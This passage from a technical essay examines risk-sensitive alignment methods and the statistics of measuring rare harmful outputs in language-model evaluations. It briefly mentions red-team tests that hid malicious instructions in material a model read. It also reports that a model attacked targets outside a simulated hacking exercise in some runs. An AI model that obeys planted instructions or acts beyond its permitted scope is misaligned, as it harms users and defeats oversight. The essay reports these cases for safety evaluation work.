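A program that flagged every record without reading it would have an F1 of 65.1%, higher than SACPO's and only 3.7 points below the best result. The CVaR version does have real skill, since it classifies 64% of the records correctly, while flagging everything would get only 48% right. But F1 and accuracy measure only how often the judgments are correct, not how dangerous the missed records were.

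### Risk across the criteria for one response

Reward-variance policy optimization, or *RVPO* (2026), is also a risk-sensitive method, but its risk is spread across the criteria for a single response. When several reward functions score a response, developers often average the scores, and good scores on some criteria can hide a failure on another. RVPO penalizes this imbalance with a LogSumExp function. For $K$ scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, a typical form is

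$$-\frac{1}{\mu}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-\mu r_k}\Big),$$

which for small $\mu$ is close to the mean minus $\mu/2$ times the variance. This is the entropic risk measure again, with the criteria in place of random outcomes.

Suppose one response scores 0.5 on all four criteria, and another scores 0.9 on three and −0.7 on the fourth. Both have a mean of 0.5. At $\mu=2$ the formula gives 0.5 for the balanced response and −0.06 for the unbalanced one, so training would favor the balanced one. A response that scores −0.7 on all four criteria has zero variance, so the formula gives −0.7, the same as the plain mean. If a model produced such a response once in a thousand attempts, the penalty would not discourage it any more than the plain mean does.

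The RVPO experiments range from two rule-based rewards to 17 criteria that language models judge. RVPO had higher mean scores than a baseline called GDPO on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions, with five training runs for each model size. Those means are reasonable evidence that RVPO balances its criteria better. A tester would have to score many individual answers and examine the lowest-scoring ones to learn about its worst health answers.

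## Methods tested with tail statistics

Researchers can test a tail claim directly by sampling many responses, sorting their scores and averaging the worst ones. Liu and colleagues do this for their risk-conditioned fine-tuning. Chittepu and colleagues compare whole cost distributions for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Both sets of results are far more relevant to a tail claim than a mean reward or a win rate. But tail statistics need checking too, because some of the published CVaR figures cannot all be correct.

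### One model with an adjustable tail level

Risk-averse RLHF trains a model for one fixed $\alpha$, so a developer who wants a different level of caution has to train another model. Liu and colleagues instead train a single model that receives $\alpha$ as an input along with the prompt. A medical service could set $\alpha$ low, and a creative-writing service could set it high.

In each training round, the algorithm draws 8 prompts, assigns each a random $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and samples 32 responses per prompt. A small neural network predicts the threshold $\eta$ below which the worst $\alpha$ of the responses to that prompt should fall. The algorithm then corrects the prediction, moving the threshold in the direction of

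$$1-\frac{\hat p}{\alpha},$$

where $\hat p$ is the fraction of responses that scored at or below it. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$. If 5 of the 32 responses are below the threshold, then $\hat p=0.156$, the expression equals −0.56, and the threshold moves down. If only 3 are below it, the expression is +0.06 and the threshold moves up slightly. It settles where a tenth of the responses lie below it, which is the VaR.

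The language model itself trains on an adjusted score. Apart from a small correction for the KL penalty, a response with regularized reward $G$ receives

$$u=\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta-G)_+.$$

With $\eta=2$ and $\alpha=0.1$, responses with $G=5$ and $G=9$ both receive 2, so the model gains nothing by improving a response that is already above the threshold. A response with $G=1$ receives −8, and one with $G=-3$ receives −48. The penalty grows with the size of the shortfall, as it should in a method that targets CVaR.

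To make the model respond to $\alpha$, the researchers left its original weights unchanged and trained five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, the parts that relate the words of a text to one another. A separate small network converted $\alpha$ into a mixture of the five. This added about 1% to the parameter count. They also tried stating the desired $\alpha$ in the prompt in plain English, which gave weaker control.

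The smallest level used in training is $\alpha=0.1$, and the sampling scheme would work poorly at much smaller levels. At $\alpha=0.1$, about 3 of the 32 responses to a prompt fall in the tail. At $\alpha=0.01$, even with a perfect threshold, 72% of prompts would have no tail response in a given round.

The paper also proves a bound for levels between the ones used in training. If the model's CVaR is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value at the trained levels, and neighboring levels are at most $h$ apart, it is within $\varepsilon+2Lh$ at every level in between. The constant $L$ is at least the full range of possible values of $G$ divided by the smallest $\alpha$. In the experiments the smallest $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 0.2, so $2Lh$ is at least four times the full range. No model can fall short by more than the full range, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings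 and the claim depends on the experiments.

### CVaR at four tail levels

Liu and colleagues test three tasks: finishing film reviews positively, continuing web text without toxicity, and responding harmlessly to prompts from 19 categories of harm. Most results use Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. To calculate the mean per-prompt CVaR, they sample 64 responses to each test prompt, average the lowest-scoring $\lceil 64\alpha\rceil$ of them, and then average over prompts. They evaluate at $\alpha$ of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to the worst 13, 26, 39 and 52 responses.

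The comparison includes models trained with risk-averse RLHF at a single fixed level. The table gives CVaR at the smallest and largest evaluation levels, averaged over five training runs. Higher scores are better. The review scores are a classifier's probability that the text is positive, and the harmlessness scores are a cost model's output with the sign reversed.

| | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
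|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the harmlessness task, the model trained at 0.1 leads the one trained at 0.9 by 2.91 points on the worst fifth of responses ($\alpha=0.2$), but by only 0.40 points on the worst four-fifths ($\alpha=0.8$). A tester who reported only the larger level would miss most of the difference. On film reviews, the model trained at 0.1 is better at $\alpha=0.2$ but worse at $\alpha=0.8$. At face value, this shows that the choice of tail level can change which model scores better.

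The reversal is statistically weak, however. The review scores have standard deviations of about 0.25 across the five runs, so the difference between two models has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.37. The lead of 0.10 at $\alpha=0.8$ is well within that margin, and the lead of 0.37 at $\alpha=0.2$ is about equal to it.

### An arithmetic check on published CVaRs

A more basic problem is that the review figures are inconsistent. The worst 52 responses to a prompt include the worst 13. The score is a probability, so the other 39 can score at most 1 each. If the worst 13 average 0.29, the average of all 52 can be at most $(13\times0.29+39\times1)/52=0.82$, but the paper gives 0.89.

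Anyone can run a fuller version of this check on a table that gives CVaR at several levels for the same model. For rewards and two levels $\alpha<\beta$, the average score of the responses between them is

$$\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta-\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}.$$

The responses are sorted, so these averages must rise from each group to the next. They also cannot exceed the highest possible score. Both rules still hold after averaging over prompts or training runs. Here each level adds exactly 13 responses to the previous one, so the published CVaRs imply the following group averages.

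| Model and task | Lowest 13 | Next 13 | Next 13 | Next 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.1, harmlessness | 8.48 | 8.88 | 9.82 | 9.38 |
| Trained at 0.9, harmlessness | 5.57 | 7.67 | 9.41 | 12.31 |
| Trained at 0.1, reviews | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Trained at 0.9, reviews | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 1.49 |

Two of the four rows are impossible. In the first, the third group scores higher than the fourth, although it should contain worse responses. In the last, two groups have average probabilities above 1. Rounding could change these values by at most a few hundredths, so the evaluation must have differed from its description, perhaps by using different prompts or a different calculation at each level. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the review result is not good evidence that rankings reverse with $\alpha$.

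The paper's tests on larger models do not resolve the doubt. In the table for Pythia-2.8B, each of the 60 averages for models trained at fixed levels equals the corresponding Pythia-70M average plus a constant (0.05 for harmlessness, 0.01 for reviews and 0.005 for toxicity). For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tested only on harmlessness, the fixed-level averages are all 0.11 or 0.12 above those of Pythia-70M. Averages from separate training runs on different models would hardly ever differ by such uniform amounts, so these tables shouldn't count as independent replications.

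### What the comparison with risk-averse RLHF measures

Even with reliable numbers, the comparison would need care because the two methods target different tails. Liu and colleagues write the objective of risk-averse RLHF as a mean per-prompt CVaR, but Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm for it selects from the whole batch, which is closer to the pooled tail. Liu and colleagues say they used the official implementation with its default settings. If so, they trained the baseline on one tail and scored it on another, while training their own method on the tail they measured.

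This should favor the new method, yet it barely beats the best fixed-level model. On harmlessness at $\alpha=0.2$, it scores 8.54 against 8.48, with standard deviations of about 0.2. This result is consistent with the paper's main claim that one adjustable model can replace several fixed ones, but it does not support a claim that the new method produces a safer tail.

A more direct test of adjustability varies the model's $\alpha$ setting but always measures CVaR over the worst fifth of responses. On harmlessness, CVaR falls from 8.55 at a setting of 0.16 to 6.12 at 0.46. On film reviews, it falls from 0.66 to 0.50. These drops are expected because a higher $\alpha$ is a less cautious setting, and they must come from the model's behavior because the evaluation level stays the same. If the researchers had changed both levels together, CVaR could have risen only because the average included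 better responses.

The paper also shows single responses at different settings. When asked how to poison a boss, the model refuses at every setting. At 0.8 it also says that any attempt should be supervised by a licensed professional, and the response scores −2.29, compared with 4.53 at 0.2. These examples show the kind of failure the cost model penalizes, but one sample per setting gives almost no information about the tail.

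All of these tails are broad. Even at $\alpha=0.2$, the CVaR averages the worst 13 of 64 responses. A response that occurs once in a thousand attempts would usually be absent from a sample of 64, and if it did appear, it would have little effect on an average of 13. The mean over prompts can also hide a few prompts with terrible tails. The researchers could reduce this problem without generating new responses by reporting the prompts with the lowest CVaRs or the average CVaR for each of the 19 harm categories.

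### A second scorer that still misses the tail

The main results depend on the same scorers that guided training, so Liu and colleagues also used Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter language model, as an independent judge. It rated responses for safety from 0 to 10, and they converted the ratings into win rates. The table gives each alternative's win rate against the risk-conditioned model on the harmlessness task. The "matched" row uses a separate risk-averse model trained for each evaluation level, and the "best of five" row uses the best of the five fixed-level models.

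| | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched risk-averse model | 56.4% | 53.2% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Best of five risk-averse models | 41.5% | 45.4% | 47.3% | 46.2% |
| Prompt instruction only | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The judge's preferences broadly agree with the cost model, which is some evidence that the model did not simply learn to exploit the cost model's mistakes. However, the $\alpha$ in these columns describes the models, and the win rates do not measure the tail.

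The sizes of the differences in CVaR and win rate do not match well either. At $\alpha=0.2$, the matched model's CVaR is 8.58, 0.04 above the risk-conditioned model's, and it wins 56.4% of comparisons. The best of the five has a CVaR 0.06 below the risk-conditioned model's and wins 41.5%. Either the judge's choices reflect differences that the cost model doesn't measure, or the win rates mostly reflect ordinary responses.

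It would have been better to average the judge's lowest ratings for each prompt. The judge had already rated responses on a numerical scale, so this would have given a CVaR from a second scorer. Liu and colleagues propose a similar procedure for future human evaluation, in which people would score a set of responses to each prompt and the researchers would average the lowest scores.

### Quantile gaps and the problem with counting only gains

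RAD compares a model's entire cost distribution with that of a reference model, which in the experiments is the model before reinforcement learning. With each model's costs sorted from lowest to highest, the gap at each quantile $q$ is the reference model's cost $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ minus the new model's cost $Q_\pi(q)$. A positive gap means that the new model is less harmful at that quantile. If no gap is negative, the new model satisfies first-order stochastic dominance.

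Requiring this exactly would be difficult, so Chittepu and colleagues add up the positive gaps and require the total to reach a minimum $\kappa$. With $w(q)$ for the weight on each quantile, the constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The weights come from a spectral risk measure, such as the mean or CVaR, so a developer can choose which part of the distribution matters most.

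The constraint counts quantiles where the new model is better and ignores those where it is worse, so a model with a worse tail can still pass. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 20 on every response, while the new model has a cost of 0 on 99% of its responses and 1,000 on the other 1%. With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, the new model is better by 20 on nine-tenths of that tail, so the weighted total of positive gaps is $0.9\times20=18$, which passes the paper's minimum of $\kappa=10$. But the new model's CVaR at 10% is $0.1\times1000=100$, five times the reference model's.

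The constraint leaves out the negative gaps, whose sizes total $0.1\times980=98$ in this example, so the true change in CVaR is $18-98=-80$. Chittepu and colleagues state that, for every spectral risk measure, the reduction in risk equals the positive gaps minus the size of the negative gaps. A minimum of $\kappa$ on the positive gaps therefore guarantees a reduction of $\kappa$ only if the negative gaps are zero. The paper asserts that the negative gaps typically approach zero as training converges, but it does not report them separately.

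The objective also does not push the reverse gaps toward zero. At a quantile where the new model is already worse than the reference model, the positive part is zero, and a small improvement does not change it. A constraint on the difference between positive and reverse gaps would close the loophole.

The training update also does not depend on how far a cost lies beyond the highest quantile. A response gets a bonus for each quantile that its cost does not exceed, so responses with costs of 50 and 500 are treated the same if both exceed every quantile. The exact gradient would divide each quantile's term by the density of costs near that quantile. The algorithm omits this density, which is hard to estimate. Because costs are usually sparse in the tail, the omission reduces the influence of the highest quantiles relative to the others.

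A model could still turn out well despite these weaknesses in the guarantee and the training signal. Its measured costs would show whether it did.

### What RAD changed in the tail

Chittepu and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and use prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. They train seven versions of RAD with different weights and compare them with Safe RLHF under the same reward and cost models. Because the reference model's mean cost was about 0, they set Safe RLHF's limit on mean cost to −10 to match RAD's $\kappa$ of 10.

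The paper lists $\alpha=0.9$ for its CVaR version, where $\alpha$ marks the point at which the tail begins. This corresponds to the worst 10%, or $\alpha=0.1$ in the notation used here. The other weight functions focus less on the tail than you might expect from their names. The second column of the table gives the share of weight that each puts on the worst 10% of costs, calculated from the published formulas and settings.

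The next two columns compare each RAD version with Safe RLHF, first by mean cost and then by the version's own weighted measure. A positive number means the RAD version has lower risk. Standard deviations over three training runs are in brackets.

| RAD version | Weight on worst 10% | Safe responses | Mean-cost difference | Difference in own measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 0.92 | +7.9 (11.2) | +7.9 (11.2) |
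| Wang | 14% | 0.96 | +5.7 (5.0) | +27.9 (15.0) |
| Linear | 19% | 0.94 | −7.3 (7.6) | −0.5 (11.6) |
| Power | 27% | 0.96 | −3.5 (6.3) | +9.5 (8.7) |
| Exponential | 27% | 0.96 | +8.2 (11.0) | +22.2 (10.0) |
| VaR, smoothed | about 41% | 0.88 | −66.1 (46.7) | −3.0 (10.9) |
| CVaR | 100% | 0.97 | −12.5 (2.8) | +56.6 (10.4) |

The CVaR version gives the clearest evidence in either paper that a ranking can depend on the tail level. It is worse than Safe RLHF by mean cost (a difference of −12.5) but better by the average of the worst 10% (+56.6). Both differences are large compared with the variation between runs. Reporting only the mean would have led to the conclusion that the method made the model more harmful.

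This is also what the objective should produce. The CVaR weights are zero for the lowest 90% of costs, so training doesn't reward making an already safe response safer. Safe RLHF does, because every reduction lowers the mean cost.

The signs of these differences are meaningful, but their sizes are hard to interpret because the paper leaves its weights unnormalized, which can multiply a version's weighted difference by an arbitrary constant. A difference of +56.6 does not necessarily mean that the average cost of the worst responses fell by 56.6 points, and it is not directly comparable with −12.5.

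The evidence for the other versions is much weaker. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the average. Only the CVaR version's tail gain is large enough for its interval to exclude zero, though the exponential version comes close. The linear and VaR versions have slightly negative average gains, so they show no tail improvement over Safe RLHF even on the measures they were meant to improve.

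Each version has its own measure, so the last column can't rank the versions against one another either. For example, the table doesn't show whether the exponential version has a better or worse CVaR at 10% than the power version. Reporting the same CVaR, in ordinary cost units, for all seven versions and Safe RLHF would have made the comparison simple.

The results are much stronger against the reference model. All seven versions have positive differences, both in mean cost and in their own measures, so the loophole in the constraint did not raise overall risk by those measures. However, a positive difference doesn't establish stochastic dominance, because large improvements at some quantiles can outweigh worse results at others, including the highest.

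### Frequency, severity and an independent judge

The cost model classifies 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. If the classifications are right, reducing the unsafe share from Safe RLHF's 7% to 3% is a substantial improvement. The uniform and VaR versions average 92% and 88% safe, below Safe RLHF, so the results don't support the paper's claim that RAD models consistently produce more safe responses than the baselines.

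These shares also help interpret the CVaR. If only 3% of responses are unsafe, the worst 10% consists mostly of responses that the cost model scores as safe. The CVaR can then fall because there are fewer unsafe responses, even if the remaining ones are just as severe.

Suppose every unsafe response has a cost of 30 and every safe one a cost of −10. If 7% of responses are unsafe, the CVaR at 10% is $(7\times30-3\times10)/10=18$. If 3% are unsafe, it is $(3\times30-7\times10)/10=2$. The CVaR falls by 16 points even though each unsafe response is as harmful as before. The CVaR at 1% would be 30 in both cases. Reporting it alongside the 10% figure would have shown whether RAD made unsafe responses less severe as well as less frequent.

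Improving the tail seems to have reduced helpfulness somewhat. When the reward model compared responses to the same prompts, the CVaR, VaR and linear versions won less often than Safe RLHF. The other four versions were about equal to Safe RLHF.

Chittepu and colleagues also tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of requests designed to provoke harmful answers, which they had not used in training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged which of two responses was less harmful. The results against Safe RLHF were as follows:

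| RAD version | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Wang | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Linear | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Power | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| VaR, smoothed | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |

The CVaR version wins 3.7 percentage points more often than it loses, but its advantage is unclear because its win and loss rates have standard deviations of 7.8 and 6.6 points across the three runs. The power version's lead is larger and more consistent, at 9.7 points, although its tail gain on BeaverTails was uncertain. The VaR version wins more often than it loses even though it had the lowest share of safe responses.

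HarmBench is a valuable test because both its prompts and its judge are new to the models. The results support the view that some RAD versions are less harmful than Safe RLHF on a typical hostile request. But they are again win rates, which don't measure severity. Many ties could mean either that both models refused or that both gave equally harmful answers. Rating the severity of each response would have distinguished these cases and made it possible to calculate tail statistics on prompts outside the training data.

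### Targets for individual quantiles

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets developers set targets for any quantile of a reward score, and for several quantiles and scores at once. For example, a developer might require the 1% quantile of a safety score to rise by a certain amount while median helpfulness stays the same. The method enforces these targets by adding terms to the reward used in ordinary RLHF.

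A quantile target fits into RLHF because it limits how often low scores occur. The 1% quantile is above −3 when fewer than 1% of responses score −3 or lower. In principle, training can achieve this by subtracting the same penalty from the reward of every response that scores −3 or lower, and raising the penalty until fewer than 1% of responses do.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on conversation and code generation, where a rare failure might be an abusive reply or insecure code. They report significantly better quality at the targeted tails and no loss in overall performance. A result at the targeted quantile is better evidence for a claim about that quantile than an improvement in the mean.

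Meeting a target for the 1% quantile would not establish that the responses beyond the quantile improved. For example, a model might give 1,000 responses, of which 15 score −3.1, 5 score −50 and the rest score above −2.9. The 1% quantile is the tenth-lowest score, −3.1. If training raises the 15 mild failures to −2.9 and does not change the 5 severe ones, the quantile rises to −2.9 and meets the target. The CVaR at 1%, which is the mean of the ten lowest scores, rises only from −26.55 to −26.45 because five of those scores are still −50.

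A second target at the 0.1% quantile would catch this failure, because the lowest score is still −50. Several targets can therefore approximate control of the whole tail if the test includes enough responses to estimate the most extreme quantile. Reporting the CVaR beyond each target would reveal any severe failures that the chosen quantiles miss.

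## Measuring how often rare harm occurs

A quantile target limits how often bad scores occur, and a tester can check that limit by counting them. The scorer only has to decide whether each response exceeds a threshold, but the test needs many responses to detect rare harm. A harm that occurs once in ten thousand responses has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of a thousand.

### Defining the harm event

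The rare-harm frequency $p=P(c(X,Y)>\tau)$ means little unless the tester specifies the severity threshold $\tau$, the prompt distribution $D$ and the policy $\pi$ that produces the responses.

The severity threshold $\tau$ should correspond to something recognizable, such as instructions that would actually work. The tester should set it before seeing results, because otherwise they could easily choose the threshold that makes their favored model look best.

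The prompt distribution $D$ matters at least as much. Developers often test on prompts selected because earlier models failed on them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared that practice with testing on ordinary conversations. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. After the model's release, they measured how often it misbehaved in actual use. Among types of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts predicted it 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

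The policy $\pi$ includes more than the model's weights. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website than through the programming interface. The website adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation, and the interface test had none.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes simulated hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

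Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so a response that users receive 1% of the time may never appear in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions. Its average score rises from 67% at the normal temperature to 75% at temperature 0.

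The tester also has to say what counts as one trial. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to read. Gray Swan estimated that 8.5% of attacks would succeed at least once in 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 8.5% would correspond to 0.6% per attempt.

### What a test without failures can exclude

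Suppose that a tester draws $n$ independent responses and none is harmful. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use it, for samples above 30, to check papers that report no complications.

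If a model produced no failures on the 83 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to test stepwise alignment, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be $1-0.05^{1/83}$, or about 3.5%. A model that fails on one prompt in a hundred would have a 43% chance of producing no failures in that test.

Solving the same equation for $n$ gives the number of failure-free trials needed to put the rate below a target with 95% confidence.

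| Target rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 |

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in total and claimed to be able to detect a new kind of misbehavior at rates as low as 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes 100,000 conversations without that misbehavior. They also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Estimating the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample requires extrapolation.

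The 95% confidence level means that a model whose rate of harm is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on which rates were plausible before the test.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many models that meet the target. With a target of 1 in 1,000 and 2,995 trials, a model whose true failure rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of passing. Allowing up to two failures in about 6,300 trials gives the same assurance about the target and raises that model's chance of passing to 39%. The tester has to choose the rule in advance, because extending the test whenever a failure turns up raises the chance of approving a bad model above 5%.

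### Intervals when failures occur

With $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval consists of the rates that are compatible with the count. Let $F$ be the number of failures in $n$ independent trials. The limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$P(F\ge k\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(F\le k\mid p_U)=0.025,$$

with $p_L=0$ when $k=0$. Because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on each side, its upper limit after a clean test is about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$.

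Many evaluations use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that it is unreliable for small tests (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation). They prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval,

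$$\frac{k+z^2/2\;\pm\;z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n+z^2/4}}{n+z^2},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The table compares the three for 10,000 responses.

| Harmful responses | Exact | Wilson | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.037% | 0 to 0.038% | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.0003% to 0.056% | 0.002% to 0.057% | −0.010% to 0.030% |
| 5 | 0.016% to 0.117% | 0.021% to 0.117% | 0.006% to 0.094% |
| 20 | 0.122% to 0.309% | 0.130% to 0.309% | 0.112% to 0.288% |

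When a test finds no failures, the normal-approximation confidence interval for the failure rate has zero width, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. With one failure, the interval includes negative rates.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. They advise in their title against using these intervals with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", but for rare harm the number of failures matters more than the number of responses. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 responses has a 37% chance of producing no failures. The normal interval then runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true rate.

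The bootstrap has the same weakness. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, so if none of them is a failure, no resample can contain one. In simulations with 15 to 100 pass-or-fail scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 82.5% of the time on average, and 16.6% of the time in the worst setting. The figures for the Wilson interval were 95.3% and 90.8%.

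When the trials are independent, the exact interval's coverage never drops below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the interval too wide, and on average it is, but its guaranteed coverage is a good reason to accept some extra width in a safety claim. The Python library SciPy calculates both the exact and the Wilson interval.

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates were plausible before the test. The choice of prior matters a lot when a test finds no harmful responses. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper from 2002, warns that different supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting results. After 83 clean responses, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of $1/85$, or 1.2%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives $0.5/84$, or 0.6%. Williams and colleagues use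 the second formula, $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, to avoid dividing by zero when they compare rates. That is sensible, but after a clean test the estimate comes from the prior and the sample size and is not an observed rate.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that rule-of-three upper limits are pessimistic and become more so when combined. Suppose a model produces no failures in 1,000 responses in each of ten equally common harm categories. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% for each category, so the average of the ten limits is also 0.3%. Pooling the data into one test of 10,000 responses gives an overall limit of 0.03%.

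Comparing one model's upper limit with another's observed rate is just as misleading. A model with 0 failures in 1,000 has an upper limit of 0.3%, and a model with 20 failures in 10,000 has an observed rate of 0.2%, but that is no reason to prefer the second model.

### Comparing two models

Most claims about tail-focused training are comparisons, and these usually need far more data than a limit for one model. Let the baseline have rate $p_A$ and the new model $p_B$, with one response from each model to each of $n$ prompts. When the two models' results are uncorrelated, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

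$$n=(z_{0.025}+z_{0.20})^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

The value $z_{0.025}=1.96$ sets the two-sided 5% level: if the rates are equal, the test reports a difference 5% of the time. The value $z_{0.20}=0.84$ sets the power, so the test detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%,

$$n\approx7.85\times\frac{0.000999+0.00049975}{0.0005^2}\approx47{,}000$$

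independent responses per model. At that size the tester would expect about 47 harmful responses from the baseline and 24 from the new model. With 10,000 responses per model the expected counts are 10 and 5, and the power is only about 25%.

The required sample depends strongly on the size of the improvement. These figures all start from a baseline rate of 0.1%.

| Reduction in harm | Responses per model | Expected harmful baseline responses |
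|---|---|---|
| 20% | 353,000 | 353 |
| 50% | 47,000 | 47 |
| 90% | 10,600 | 11 |

If the baseline rate were 0.01%, the required numbers of responses would be ten times larger, but the expected number of harmful responses would stay about the same. A tester can therefore plan around the number of harmful responses the study needs. With as few as 11 expected, the normal approximation is rough and an exact calculation is safer.

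Small counts vary a lot from run to run, even when nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, notes that two tests of the same model can give results that differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If the true rate of harmful responses is 0.1%, one run of 10,000 responses could easily contain 8 harmful ones and the next 13.

A perfect score does not by itself show that one model is safer than another. Suppose two models produce harmful responses at the same rate and are tested on the same number of samples. If the test finds three harmful responses in total, there is a 25% chance that all three came from the same model. If one model has no harmful responses, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the two-sided 5% level.

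Miller recommends testing both models on the same prompts and analyzing the difference on each prompt. This reduces the required sample when the models fail on the same prompts. In the most favorable case, certain prompts always elicit harm from the baseline, and the new model fixes half of them without introducing new failures. The models then differ on only 0.05% of prompts, and the required sample drops from 47,000 to about 15,700. If every prompt has the same small chance of eliciting harm, pairing does not reduce the sample.

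### Why repeated responses count for less

The calculations above assume independent responses to independently drawn prompts. Testers often sample several responses to each prompt because new prompts are harder to obtain. But a prompt that has elicited harm once is more likely than others to do so again, so repeated responses provide less information about the overall rate than the same number of responses to different prompts.

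Miller divides the variance of a score into differences between prompts, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, and chance variation among responses to the same prompt, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$. With $m$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\Big).$$

Extra responses reduce only the second part. If $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts, this becomes

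$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{mK}\,\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big].$$

The first factor is the variance for $mK$ independent responses. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing $mK$ by it gives the effective sample size. For a rare harm, $\rho$ is approximately the probability that a second response to a prompt is harmful when the first one was.

Suppose 1% of prompts elicit harm 10% of the time and the rest never do. The overall rate is 0.1%, and $\rho$ is about 0.1. If a tester samples 50 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the design effect is $1+49\times0.1=5.9$, so the 50,000 responses give an effective sample size of only about 8,500. Detecting a halving of the rate would take about 277,000 responses at 50 per prompt, ignoring any gain from pairing, although 50,000 independent responses would be enough. Sampling more responses to the same 1,000 prompts could never raise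 the effective sample size above about 10,000.

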